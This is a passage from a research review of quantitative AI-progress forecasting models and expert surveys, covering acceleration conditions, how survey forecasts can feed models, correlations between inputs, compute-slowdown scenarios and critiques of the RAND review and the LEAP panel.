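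Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate how research effort responds to capabilities. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems by $\gamma$, which expresses how many additional copies of an AI system would match a gain in its quality. Older studies put $\gamma$ at 0.15 to 0.3 for each point of the capability score. A 9% response would therefore require running AI systems to take up about 30% to 60% of research spending, and the 15% threshold would require at least half. These calculations are rough, but they conflict with Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that the share is still small. Either companies already spend far more on AI labour than assumed, the estimates of $\gamma$ are too low, or the 9% is too high. The last seems quite likely, because the 9% relies on the staff reports of a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues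 themselves doubt.

### When acceleration spreads or stalls

In another loop, more capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that includes this loop but don't estimate it, partly because they expect it to work more slowly.

Their figures allow a crude estimate for AI companies. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year and training compute 4.5x, an elasticity of 6.5 gives a rise of about 17 points a year. Revenue has grown about 3x a year, or roughly 6.5% per point on a logarithmic scale. With the 9% for research and two-thirds of research spending going to compute, the three parts of the condition are about 0.56 for research, 0.42 for training compute and 0.28 for research compute, which add up to 1.26, above the threshold of 1. If the fourfold gain reported by staff were twofold instead, the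 sum would be 0.98.

This calculation assumes that all revenue growth comes from better AI and leaves out the outside investment that pays for much of the spending, so it can't show that acceleration is under way. It does show that including revenue can change the conclusion.

Acceleration may also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the compute, and AI helps improve only one of them. Cunningham and colleagues write total efficiency as $1/A = 1/A_1 + 1/A_2$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the two steps. Making one step ten times as efficient raises total efficiency 1.8-fold, and making it infinitely efficient would only double it. Gains also end when a process has a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

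AI might also improve rapidly at research on algorithms but more slowly at other work. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and AI may make similar gains on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding and parts of mathematics. Economic growth depends on broader abilities, for which suitable data may be scarcer. A survey that asks only when "AI progress" will accelerate cannot distinguish rapid progress in algorithms research from rapid progress in these broader abilities.

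Two of the authors discuss the paper in an informal note from METR (2026). They call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they are most uncertain about how AI capabilities affect the pace of algorithmic progress. They conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because there isn't overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks.

### Where a survey answer can go

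In Cotra's biological anchors model, a modeller can simply replace the assumed trend in hardware prices with an expert's forecast. Most of the newer models don't allow this substitution. The table shows how each model treats the three trends and how a modeller could use a survey forecast with it.

| Model | Hardware prices | Spending | Algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Generated by research; forecast is a check | Partly assumed; forecast can replace that part | Generated by research; forecast is a check |
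| GATE | Generated by research; forecast is a check | Chosen by the social planner; forecast is a check | Generated by research; forecast is a check |
| AI 2027 timelines | Not separate from the time-horizon trend | Not separate from the time-horizon trend | Not separate; answers about AI speed-ups can replace assumed ones |
| AI Futures Model | Part of assumed compute growth; forecast can help replace it | Part of assumed compute growth; forecast can help replace it | Generated by research; forecast is a check |
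| Cunningham and colleagues, basic version | Left out, with compute held fixed | Left out, with compute held fixed | Generated by research; past growth sets a parameter |

Brundage recommended treating hardware as an independent variable, which would have let modelers use a forecast as the input. Davidson and Epoch AI instead make hardware depend on research, partly so that AI can accelerate it. This makes the models more complete but harder to combine with surveys.

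The difficulty is clearest in models that calculate algorithmic progress from research effort. If the modeller fixed the rate at an expert's 0.30 OOM a year, more researchers, cheaper experiments or better AI systems would no longer affect algorithmic progress, and the modeller would again be multiplying separate trends.

A forecast can still help set a parameter, such as the return to research. Suppose human research effort grows by 0.40 OOM a year and an expert expects algorithms to improve by 0.30 OOM a year (all figures here are invented). The return is then 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If AI systems add another 0.10 OOM a year to research effort, the model projects algorithmic progress of 0.75 × 0.50, or 0.375 OOM a year. But if the expert had already counted the help from AI, the return should have been 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. Using 0.75 counts that help twice, and after ten years the model projects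 algorithms about 5.6 times as efficient as the expert predicted.

A single answer therefore cannot separate the return to research from AI's contribution. A survey could ask for two forecasts, one for the world the expert expects and one for a world in which AI tools never improve beyond today's. The second forecast gives the return on human effort, and the difference between the two shows how much the expert thinks AI will add.

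A modeller who has set the parameters from other evidence can also check them against forecasts. In Davidson's best-guess case, crossing the 4 OOM gap takes about twelve years without automation and five with it, or an average of about 0.33 and 0.8 OOM a year. An expert who expects 0.35 OOM a year during takeoff is close to the case without automation. Either the expert doubts that AI will speed up research much or didn't consider it, and a follow-up question could establish which.

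Survey answers fit most naturally where a model needs a judgement about something other than a trend. For Davidson's gap, a survey could ask how much more effective compute AI would need to do every cognitive task than to do a fifth of them. For Cunningham and colleagues' model, managers' answers about doubling staff and compute would help estimate how quickly a shortage of experiments weakens the loop. Experts may have little basis for such answers, but modellers currently have to guess these values themselves.

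### Immature models and a flawed review of them

Sarma and colleagues judge that methods for forecasting AGI are still at an early stage. They compare models based on compute to early climate projections. The stakes are high, nobody understands the underlying processes well, and events that could test the models are rare. Usually one team or even one person builds an influential model, and others seldom try to reproduce its results, check its code for errors or vary its assumptions systematically. They also cite a critic who observes that people who start with different views about the brain's computing power may be almost unmoved by the calculations that follow.

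Language models drafted most of the RAND text, so its descriptions of individual models need checking against the originals. For example, it describes takeoff in Davidson's model as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. But Davidson measures takeoff from when AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can perform all of them, so his takeoff ends about where RAND's begins. He treats the step to superintelligence separately and guesses that it would take less than a year. A reader who combined his three-year median with RAND's definition would therefore greatly overestimate how long Davidson expects that step to take.

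The report also misstates how the 2023 AI Impacts survey defined machine intelligence. In one passage, it says the survey asked about machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, which is Müller and Bostrom's definition. The survey asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The RAND summary is closer, describing machines that outperform people at every task.

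These errors make the report unreliable as a summary of the models, but they don't refute its claim that nobody has systematically replicated either Cotra's or Davidson's model. The evidence on Davidson's model is consistent with that claim. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, but it did so as part of Davidson's project. Kannegieter's review and titotal's critique are independent but are the work of individuals. The public versions of Davidson's model and GATE at least make it easy to try other assumptions.

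Sarma and colleagues recommend that organisations independent of the modellers challenge the main assumptions, publish how much each assumption affects the result, and compare predictions with outcomes as evidence arrives. They want several kinds of institution to do this, including universities and governments, so that the work outlasts any one funder.

### Predictions and outcomes

So far, outcomes have mainly tested the models' inputs. John Crox's comparison, mentioned earlier, put algorithmic progress at 3.0x a year and Davidson's expectation at 1.3x. Davidson's own summary implies a figure closer to 2x, since it describes software as already doubling roughly once a year. His model underestimated algorithmic progress on either reading, by 0.37 OOM a year if the figure was 1.3x and by 0.18 if it was 2x.

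Crox's figures of 3.0x a year for algorithms and 3.6x for physical compute multiply to about 10.8x, or 1.03 OOM, a year for effective compute. Davidson expected 0.7 OOM a year at the start of takeoff, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because his applies to a later period, when training runs might already use a large share of the world's chips. If the recent pace lasted, the 4 OOM gap would take about four years to cross instead of eight, even without further acceleration.

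Updating the inputs can change a model's forecast dates considerably. Sarma and colleagues cite analyses that used recent trends in compute-based models and got central estimates around 2030 rather than 2040. But better inputs improve a forecast only if the rest of the model is right, and no outcome has yet confirmed that reaching a given level of effective compute produces AI that can do every cognitive task.

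The shift of three to five years between the AI Futures Project's models is a revision, not an observed result. Even an accurate record of investment would be an ambiguous test of GATE. If companies spent half as much as the model's basic version calculates, they might be investing too little, or the model might overstate the benefits.

Reliable tests also need reliable measures of capability. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in a widely used set of exam questions 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data. Prior exposure to test questions could appear as progress in models of AI development that are calibrated to benchmark scores, such as Cunningham and colleagues'.

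Forecasts can also change the outcomes that would test them. Moore's law began as an observation about chips, but the industry used it as a common target, and companies expected to lose to competitors if they fell behind it. A prediction of rapid AI progress could attract the money that makes it come true, or lead governments to slow development. In either case, the outcome would be weaker evidence about whether the model's causal assumptions were right.

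Some tests are possible before AGI. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could publish fairly easily, including the compute used for recent models, how many of their staff are researchers, and the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems. If that share were 5%, their two methods of estimating AI's effect on research would give results that differ by a factor of at least six, and at least one method would have to change.

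## From uncertain answers to alternative scenarios

Even when a planner has experts' answers in common units and a model that accepts them, the answers are still ranges. A scenario is a single path of inputs and capabilities over time, so the planner also needs to know which values can occur together and how often.

### The Uncertain Future

Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) presented an early tool for this problem in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, a web application called The Uncertain Future. They objected that the best-known futurists each told one story, often without probabilities, and that even experts become overconfident about futures they can easily picture. Users of their tool instead entered probability distributions, with separate estimates for how long Moore's law might continue, how much computation it might take to model a brain, and how likely a nuclear war or similar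 disruption was. Someone who knew nothing about nuclear risk could adopt the expert estimates listed beside the entry box. The tool then returned a probability distribution over scenarios.

The calculation uses a *continuous-time Bayes net*. A Bayes net is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which an arrow runs from each quantity to those it directly influences. For each quantity $x_i$, the modeller supplies probabilities that depend only on its direct causes. Multiplying them gives the probability of a complete scenario:

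$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{direct causes of } x_i)$$

This greatly reduces the number of questions. Ten yes-or-no quantities have 1,024 combinations, but if no quantity has more than two direct causes, 40 probabilities are enough. In the continuous-time version, a quantity can change at any moment, at a rate that depends on the current state of its causes. For example, if Moore's law ends at a rate of 4% a year, the probability that it lasts twenty years is $e^{-0.04 \times 20}$, or 45%. A war could raise that rate.

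Rayhawk and colleagues fixed the diagram in advance and took the numbers from experts' impressions or from the user. They report that for many users, the future that seemed most likely turned out to have less than half of the total probability. If five independent components each have an 80% chance of going as expected, the chance that all five do is 33%.

But that figure depends on the five components being independent. If they always went right or wrong together, the expected future would still have a probability of 80%. The tool's designers describe the components as "relatively independent", which makes them easier to think about one at a time, but the tool may then give combinations of them the wrong probabilities.

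Suppose hardware progress and algorithmic progress each have a 4% chance of ending each year (an invented figure). In one scenario, they end for unrelated reasons. In the other, half of each one's risk comes from events that would end both, such as a war or a financial crash.

| After 20 years | Unrelated reasons | Half of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 20% | 30% |
| Only one continues | 50% | 30% |
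| Neither continues | 30% | 40% |

In both columns, hardware and algorithmic progress each have a 45% chance of continuing. Yet the most likely future is a mixed one in the first column and a complete stop in the second.

A Bayes net can handle this by including the war or the crash as a cause of both. But the diagram was fixed, so a user who thought of another shared cause couldn't add it. Separate entry boxes also don't capture any connection between a user's errors. Someone who is too optimistic about technology in general will probably overestimate several components at once. Rayhawk and colleagues acknowledge that they made many simplifications, and they hoped to build a platform where others could add parts. They also argue that older forecasting methods approximate the same kind of calculation. One such method, trend impact analysis, extends a historical curve and then adjusts it for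 possible surprises.

### How correlation changes the range

For growth rates, correlation does the same work as shared causes. If two rates have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $\rho$, their sum has the standard deviation

$$s = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + 2\rho s_1 s_2}$$

In the invented example from the start, hardware price performance grows by 0.12 OOM a year, and algorithmic efficiency and spending by 0.30 each. Suppose that the last two are each uncertain by 0.2 OOM a year and that hardware is certain. The target is again 3.6 OOM away, and the rates follow normal distributions:

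| Correlation | Spread of total growth, OOM a year | Chance of reaching the target within 4 years | Chance that it takes over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.20 | 18% | 4% |
| 0 | 0.28 | 26% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 32% | 17% |

The median is five years in every row, but the chance of waiting more than ten years is over four times as high in the last row as in the first. A planner who looks only at the median won't notice this difference.

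Even the sign of the correlation is debatable. It could be positive, because enthusiastic investors pay for both researchers and chips, but some of the tournament's teams expected better algorithms to hold spending down, which would make it negative.

Hardly anyone can state a correlation directly, but an expert can answer a conditional question: "Suppose you learn in 2031 that algorithms improved at the rate you now consider your 90th percentile. What is your new median for spending growth?" In a normal distribution, the 90th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the median, or 0.26 OOM here. If the expert raises the median for spending growth from 0.30 to 0.43, dividing the increase of 0.13 by 0.26 gives a correlation of 0.5.

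As a check, a survey could ask for the chance that both rates exceed their medians. For normal distributions, it equals

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

This gives 25% for unrelated rates, 33% for a correlation of 0.5, and 40% for 0.8. An expert who raised the spending forecast to 0.43 and then answered 25% should reconsider one of the answers.

A single correlation also assumes that the link is equally strong in good times and bad. But a crash might cut both spending and research, while a boom might raise only spending. In that case it is better to collect two pairs of forecasts, one assuming a crash and the other assuming no crash.

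### Running the model once for each expert

Experts also disagree with each other, and a modeller who takes the median answer to each question can end up with a combination that no expert believes. Suppose three experts estimate the growth of effective compute and its distance from some target:

| Expert | Growth, OOM a year | Distance, OOM | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 3 | 10 |
| Second | 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
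| Third | 0.9 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Median of each column of answers | 0.6 | 3 | 5 |

Running the model on the experts' median answers gives five years. Running it on each expert's own answers gives ten years for two experts and about two years for the other, which suggests two distinct scenarios and gives a median of ten years. The median answers combine the second expert's fast growth with the first expert's short distance to the target, although the second expert believes the target is much further away.

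The range of scenarios also has to reflect each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that uncertainty within individuals and disagreement between them each account for roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts. If that also holds for growth rates, using only each expert's best guess discards about half the variance and makes the range about 30% too narrow. Using only one typical expert's range has the same effect. The finding is for the panel's questions as a whole, so the split may be different for hardware or algorithms.

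The Forecasting Research Institute's exercise with Cotra's model used group medians. A 2018 survey of conference attendees, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), came closer to what a modeller needs. The researchers asked each respondent for the years by which several milestones would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and fitted a curve to each person's answers. They also showed everyone a chart in which the compute used for leading AI systems doubled every 3.5 months, and asked how likely this trend was to last another five or ten years.

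These were separate questions, so no respondent said when a milestone would arrive if the trend ended. An analyst could compare respondents who expected the trend to end with those who didn't, but this would show differences between people rather than how one person's forecast would change. Those who expected the trend to end might give later dates only because they are more cautious about everything.

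With complete answers, the modeller can draw many combinations of inputs from each expert's joint distribution, run the model on each and pool the results. The modeller then groups the runs by something that matters to the decision, such as whether compute growth slows before the target. Each group is a scenario, and its share of the runs is its probability. To illustrate a scenario, the modeller should pick one actual run from the middle of the group, because averaging each input separately would bring back the problem of combinations that nobody believes.

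### Slower compute, with and without its consequences

Modellers often build scenarios more directly, by changing one input and holding the rest fixed. An appendix to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* shows the effects of a few important parameters. Changing one input is a good way to find out which numbers matter, but the result may describe a world that couldn't exist. Users of Davidson's model and GATE can instead change a cause and let the model calculate its effects.

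The two methods give very different answers about slower growth in compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the growth of METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which also take compute. In the long run

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A), \qquad g_A = r\,g_E$$

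where $g_Y$, $g_C$, $g_A$ and $g_E$ are the growth rates of the time horizon, training compute, algorithmic efficiency and compute for experiments, and $r$ is the return to research. If developers split their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, $g_E$ equals $g_C$, and the horizon's growth is $\gamma(1 + r)\,g_C$. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon.

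Whitfill and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They put algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year, or 0.55 OOM. If the horizon doubles every seven months, these figures imply that compute grew by 0.59 OOM a year. That is enough to compare the two methods:

| Assumption | Compute, OOM a year | Algorithms, OOM a year | Horizon doubles every | Years for a hundredfold rise |
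|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past pace | 0.59 | 0.55 | 7 months | 3.9 |
| Compute growth halved, algorithms held fixed | 0.29 | 0.55 | 9.4 months | 5.2 |
| Compute growth halved, algorithms slow down too | 0.29 | 0.27 | 14 months | 7.8 |

Holding algorithms fixed, the slowdown costs a little over a year. Carried through the model, it costs almost four.

The same comparison applies to the planner's question about hardware. If price performance stopped improving and spending kept growing at the same rate, compute growth would fall by about 0.11 OOM a year. The horizon would then grow 10% more slowly if algorithmic progress held steady and 19% more slowly if algorithmic progress slowed in response.

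The larger delay depends on the strong assumption that compute for experiments is the only input that limits algorithmic research. Whitfill and colleagues state that this assumption rules out an acceleration driven by software alone. If AI systems could replace experiments with better ideas, the outcome would be closer to the middle row, or horizons might grow faster than in any row.

They also try a version in which human researchers contribute, and find that halving compute growth cuts the horizon's growth by about 45%. Their formula seems to give two-thirds of the weight to labour, whereas Ho and Whitfill gave two-thirds to compute. The difference hardly matters, because with compute growing 4.5x a year, the two weightings give cuts of 43% and 47%.

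The reason compute growth slows also matters. If investors lose interest, companies will hire fewer researchers as well, and the full 50% applies, but if electricity runs short, companies could spend the spare money on staff. The model takes a path for compute as given, so the planner has to decide which cause to assume.

For their own forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used press reports of OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030 and assumed that hardware would keep improving at its past rate. In this scenario, compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Systems that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than they would if the past trend continued, because more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period.

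The evidence for the proportional slowdown is limited. Whitfill and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ by comparing small and large models from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, but the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models. If the flattening is real, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. The 95% interval for the estimate of algorithmic progress runs from 1.9x to 37x a year.

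A deeper problem is that compute grew steadily throughout 2019–2025, so the data contain no slowdown to learn from. The proportionality comes from the equations. It also requires the horizon to grow steadily, but as noted earlier, more recent data suggest that this growth may be speeding up.

### Describing whole futures for experts to judge

A survey can also describe complete scenarios instead of inputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) outlines three possible courses for AI progress up to 2030. Progress could slow or plateau (for instance because data or energy run short), continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. Attendees at the Threshold 2030 conference received three scenarios of AI capabilities and then built causal models of the economic effects, according to the *Conference Report*.

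The best-known example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios in 2025. The panel has more than 300 experts, including economists, computer scientists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. In the slow scenario, AI systems can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes, but AI rarely solves difficult scientific problems. In the rapid scenario, AI can write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compress years of research into days or weeks. The scenarios describe what AI can do at a reasonable cost, whether or not anyone uses it.

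These descriptions leave out hardware prices, spending and algorithms. Two experts could both favour the moderate scenario, one expecting chips to keep improving and the other expecting better algorithms to make up for a hardware stall. A planner worried about chips could not tell from their answers that they disagree about hardware.

Yarrow Bouchard, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected in November 2025 that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress. A respondent who expected AI to stagnate had no matching option, and the description may have raised other people's expectations. Connacher Murphy, an author of the panel's report, replied that respondents only had to say which scenario would match best, so "slow" also covered any slower progress. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already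 arrived. If respondents disagree that much about the present, their answers are hard to compare, whether Bouchard or Murphy is right.

Measuring how much a question's framing matters requires asking more than one version of it. Bouchard points to an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in per cent, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of other rare events. Murphy considers this mainly a problem with measuring very low probabilities. That seems fair, but the panel's scenario question needs a similar test. Murphy says the institute is running experiments on framing.

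The more technical objection, described earlier, is to reading predicted shares of the panel as probabilities. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the two can be. If someone gives rapid progress a probability $p$, and expects a share $a$ of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share $b$ if it doesn't, the expected share is

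$$s = pa + (1-p)\,b$$

With $p$ at 23%, $a$ at 90% and $b$ at 20%, the expected share is 36%. This is the best answer under the institute's scoring rule, which penalises squared errors. If the rule penalised absolute errors, the best answer would be 20%.

Working backwards from a predicted share to a probability is just as uncertain, because the experts weren't asked for $a$ or $b$. On average, they predicted that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" and 28% "slow". If they all expected 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" rightly and 20% to choose it wrongly, as above, a share of 23% would imply a probability of only 4%. If they expected just 5% to choose it wrongly, the same share would imply a probability of 21%.

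Respondents may not have made this distinction. At least one superforecaster admitted that he had answered with his own probability, and titotal suspects that many others did too, because the scenario descriptions take up several pages. The original reading happens to be correct for anyone who answered this way.

By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the wording in its report and its announcement. It defended the question itself, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. titotal's proposal would keep this advantage by asking first for the respondent's own probability, then for the panel's most likely choice and the share who would agree if the respondent turned out to be right.

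The Forecasting Research Institute's later work reports probabilities directly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists on average give a 14% chance that progress by 2030 will most closely match a rapid scenario, and a 61% chance that it will most closely match either a moderate or a rapid one. The 14% is not comparable with the panel's 23%, because the respondents, the scenario and the question all differ. The study also collected economic forecasts conditional on rapid progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a further wave of the panel, in which the institute asked when a rapid scenario would arrive.

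### Six years of progress in two

A 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about effective compute as a single quantity. Experts gave a 20% chance of six years' worth of growth happening within two years, while superforecasters gave it an 8% chance.

To make this precise, METR had to specify how to compare models of very different ability. In its question, a team has the older algorithms, more compute and about three months to adapt to the extra compute, and a panel of experts judges whether the resulting model is as economically valuable as the newer one. Unlike measures based on text prediction, this comparison counts gains from post-training. But no such panel exists, so the forecasters were estimating the result of an imaginary comparison.

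Answers to the conditional questions showed where the groups differed. If AI systems outperformed people at month-long research projects, superforecasters would raise their estimate from 8% to 18% and experts would barely change theirs, so the gap between the groups would shrink from 12 points to 2.5. If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs, superforecasters can give the condition at most a 44% chance, because 44% of 18% is already about 8%, their entire unconditional estimate. Experts either expect such systems anyway or think they would make little difference.

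Other conditions were less useful. If AI beat people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks, neither group's forecast would change much, since many participants already expected this by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the pilot would consider the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain sceptical. The pilot had only 18 participants, and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude, so these patterns could easily change in a larger survey.

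When asked about the total, a forecaster takes account of how hardware, spending and algorithms affect each other, so nobody has to guess a correlation or worry about counting a gain twice. But a planner can't tell from the answer how much each one contributes. With the invented growth rates from the start, a threefold acceleration means going from 0.72 to 2.16 OOM a year. If the whole increase came from algorithms, they would have to improve about 55x a year. If algorithms kept their old pace, physical compute would have to grow about 72x a year. Both scenarios count equally towards the 20%, even though a limit on chip production would directly block the growth in compute and might only slow the algorithmic progress.

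The pilot partly made up for this by asking about the components separately. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and that post-training was the component most likely to speed up. So the 20% seems to depend mostly on better algorithms, although the hardware needed to find them still matters.

A survey that collects full ranges for both the total and each component would also let readers calculate the correlation between the components, which they can't get from separate questions. If an expert's uncertainty is 0.2 OOM a year for algorithms, 0.2 for physical compute and 0.35 for their sum, the formula for the spread gives a correlation of about 0.53.
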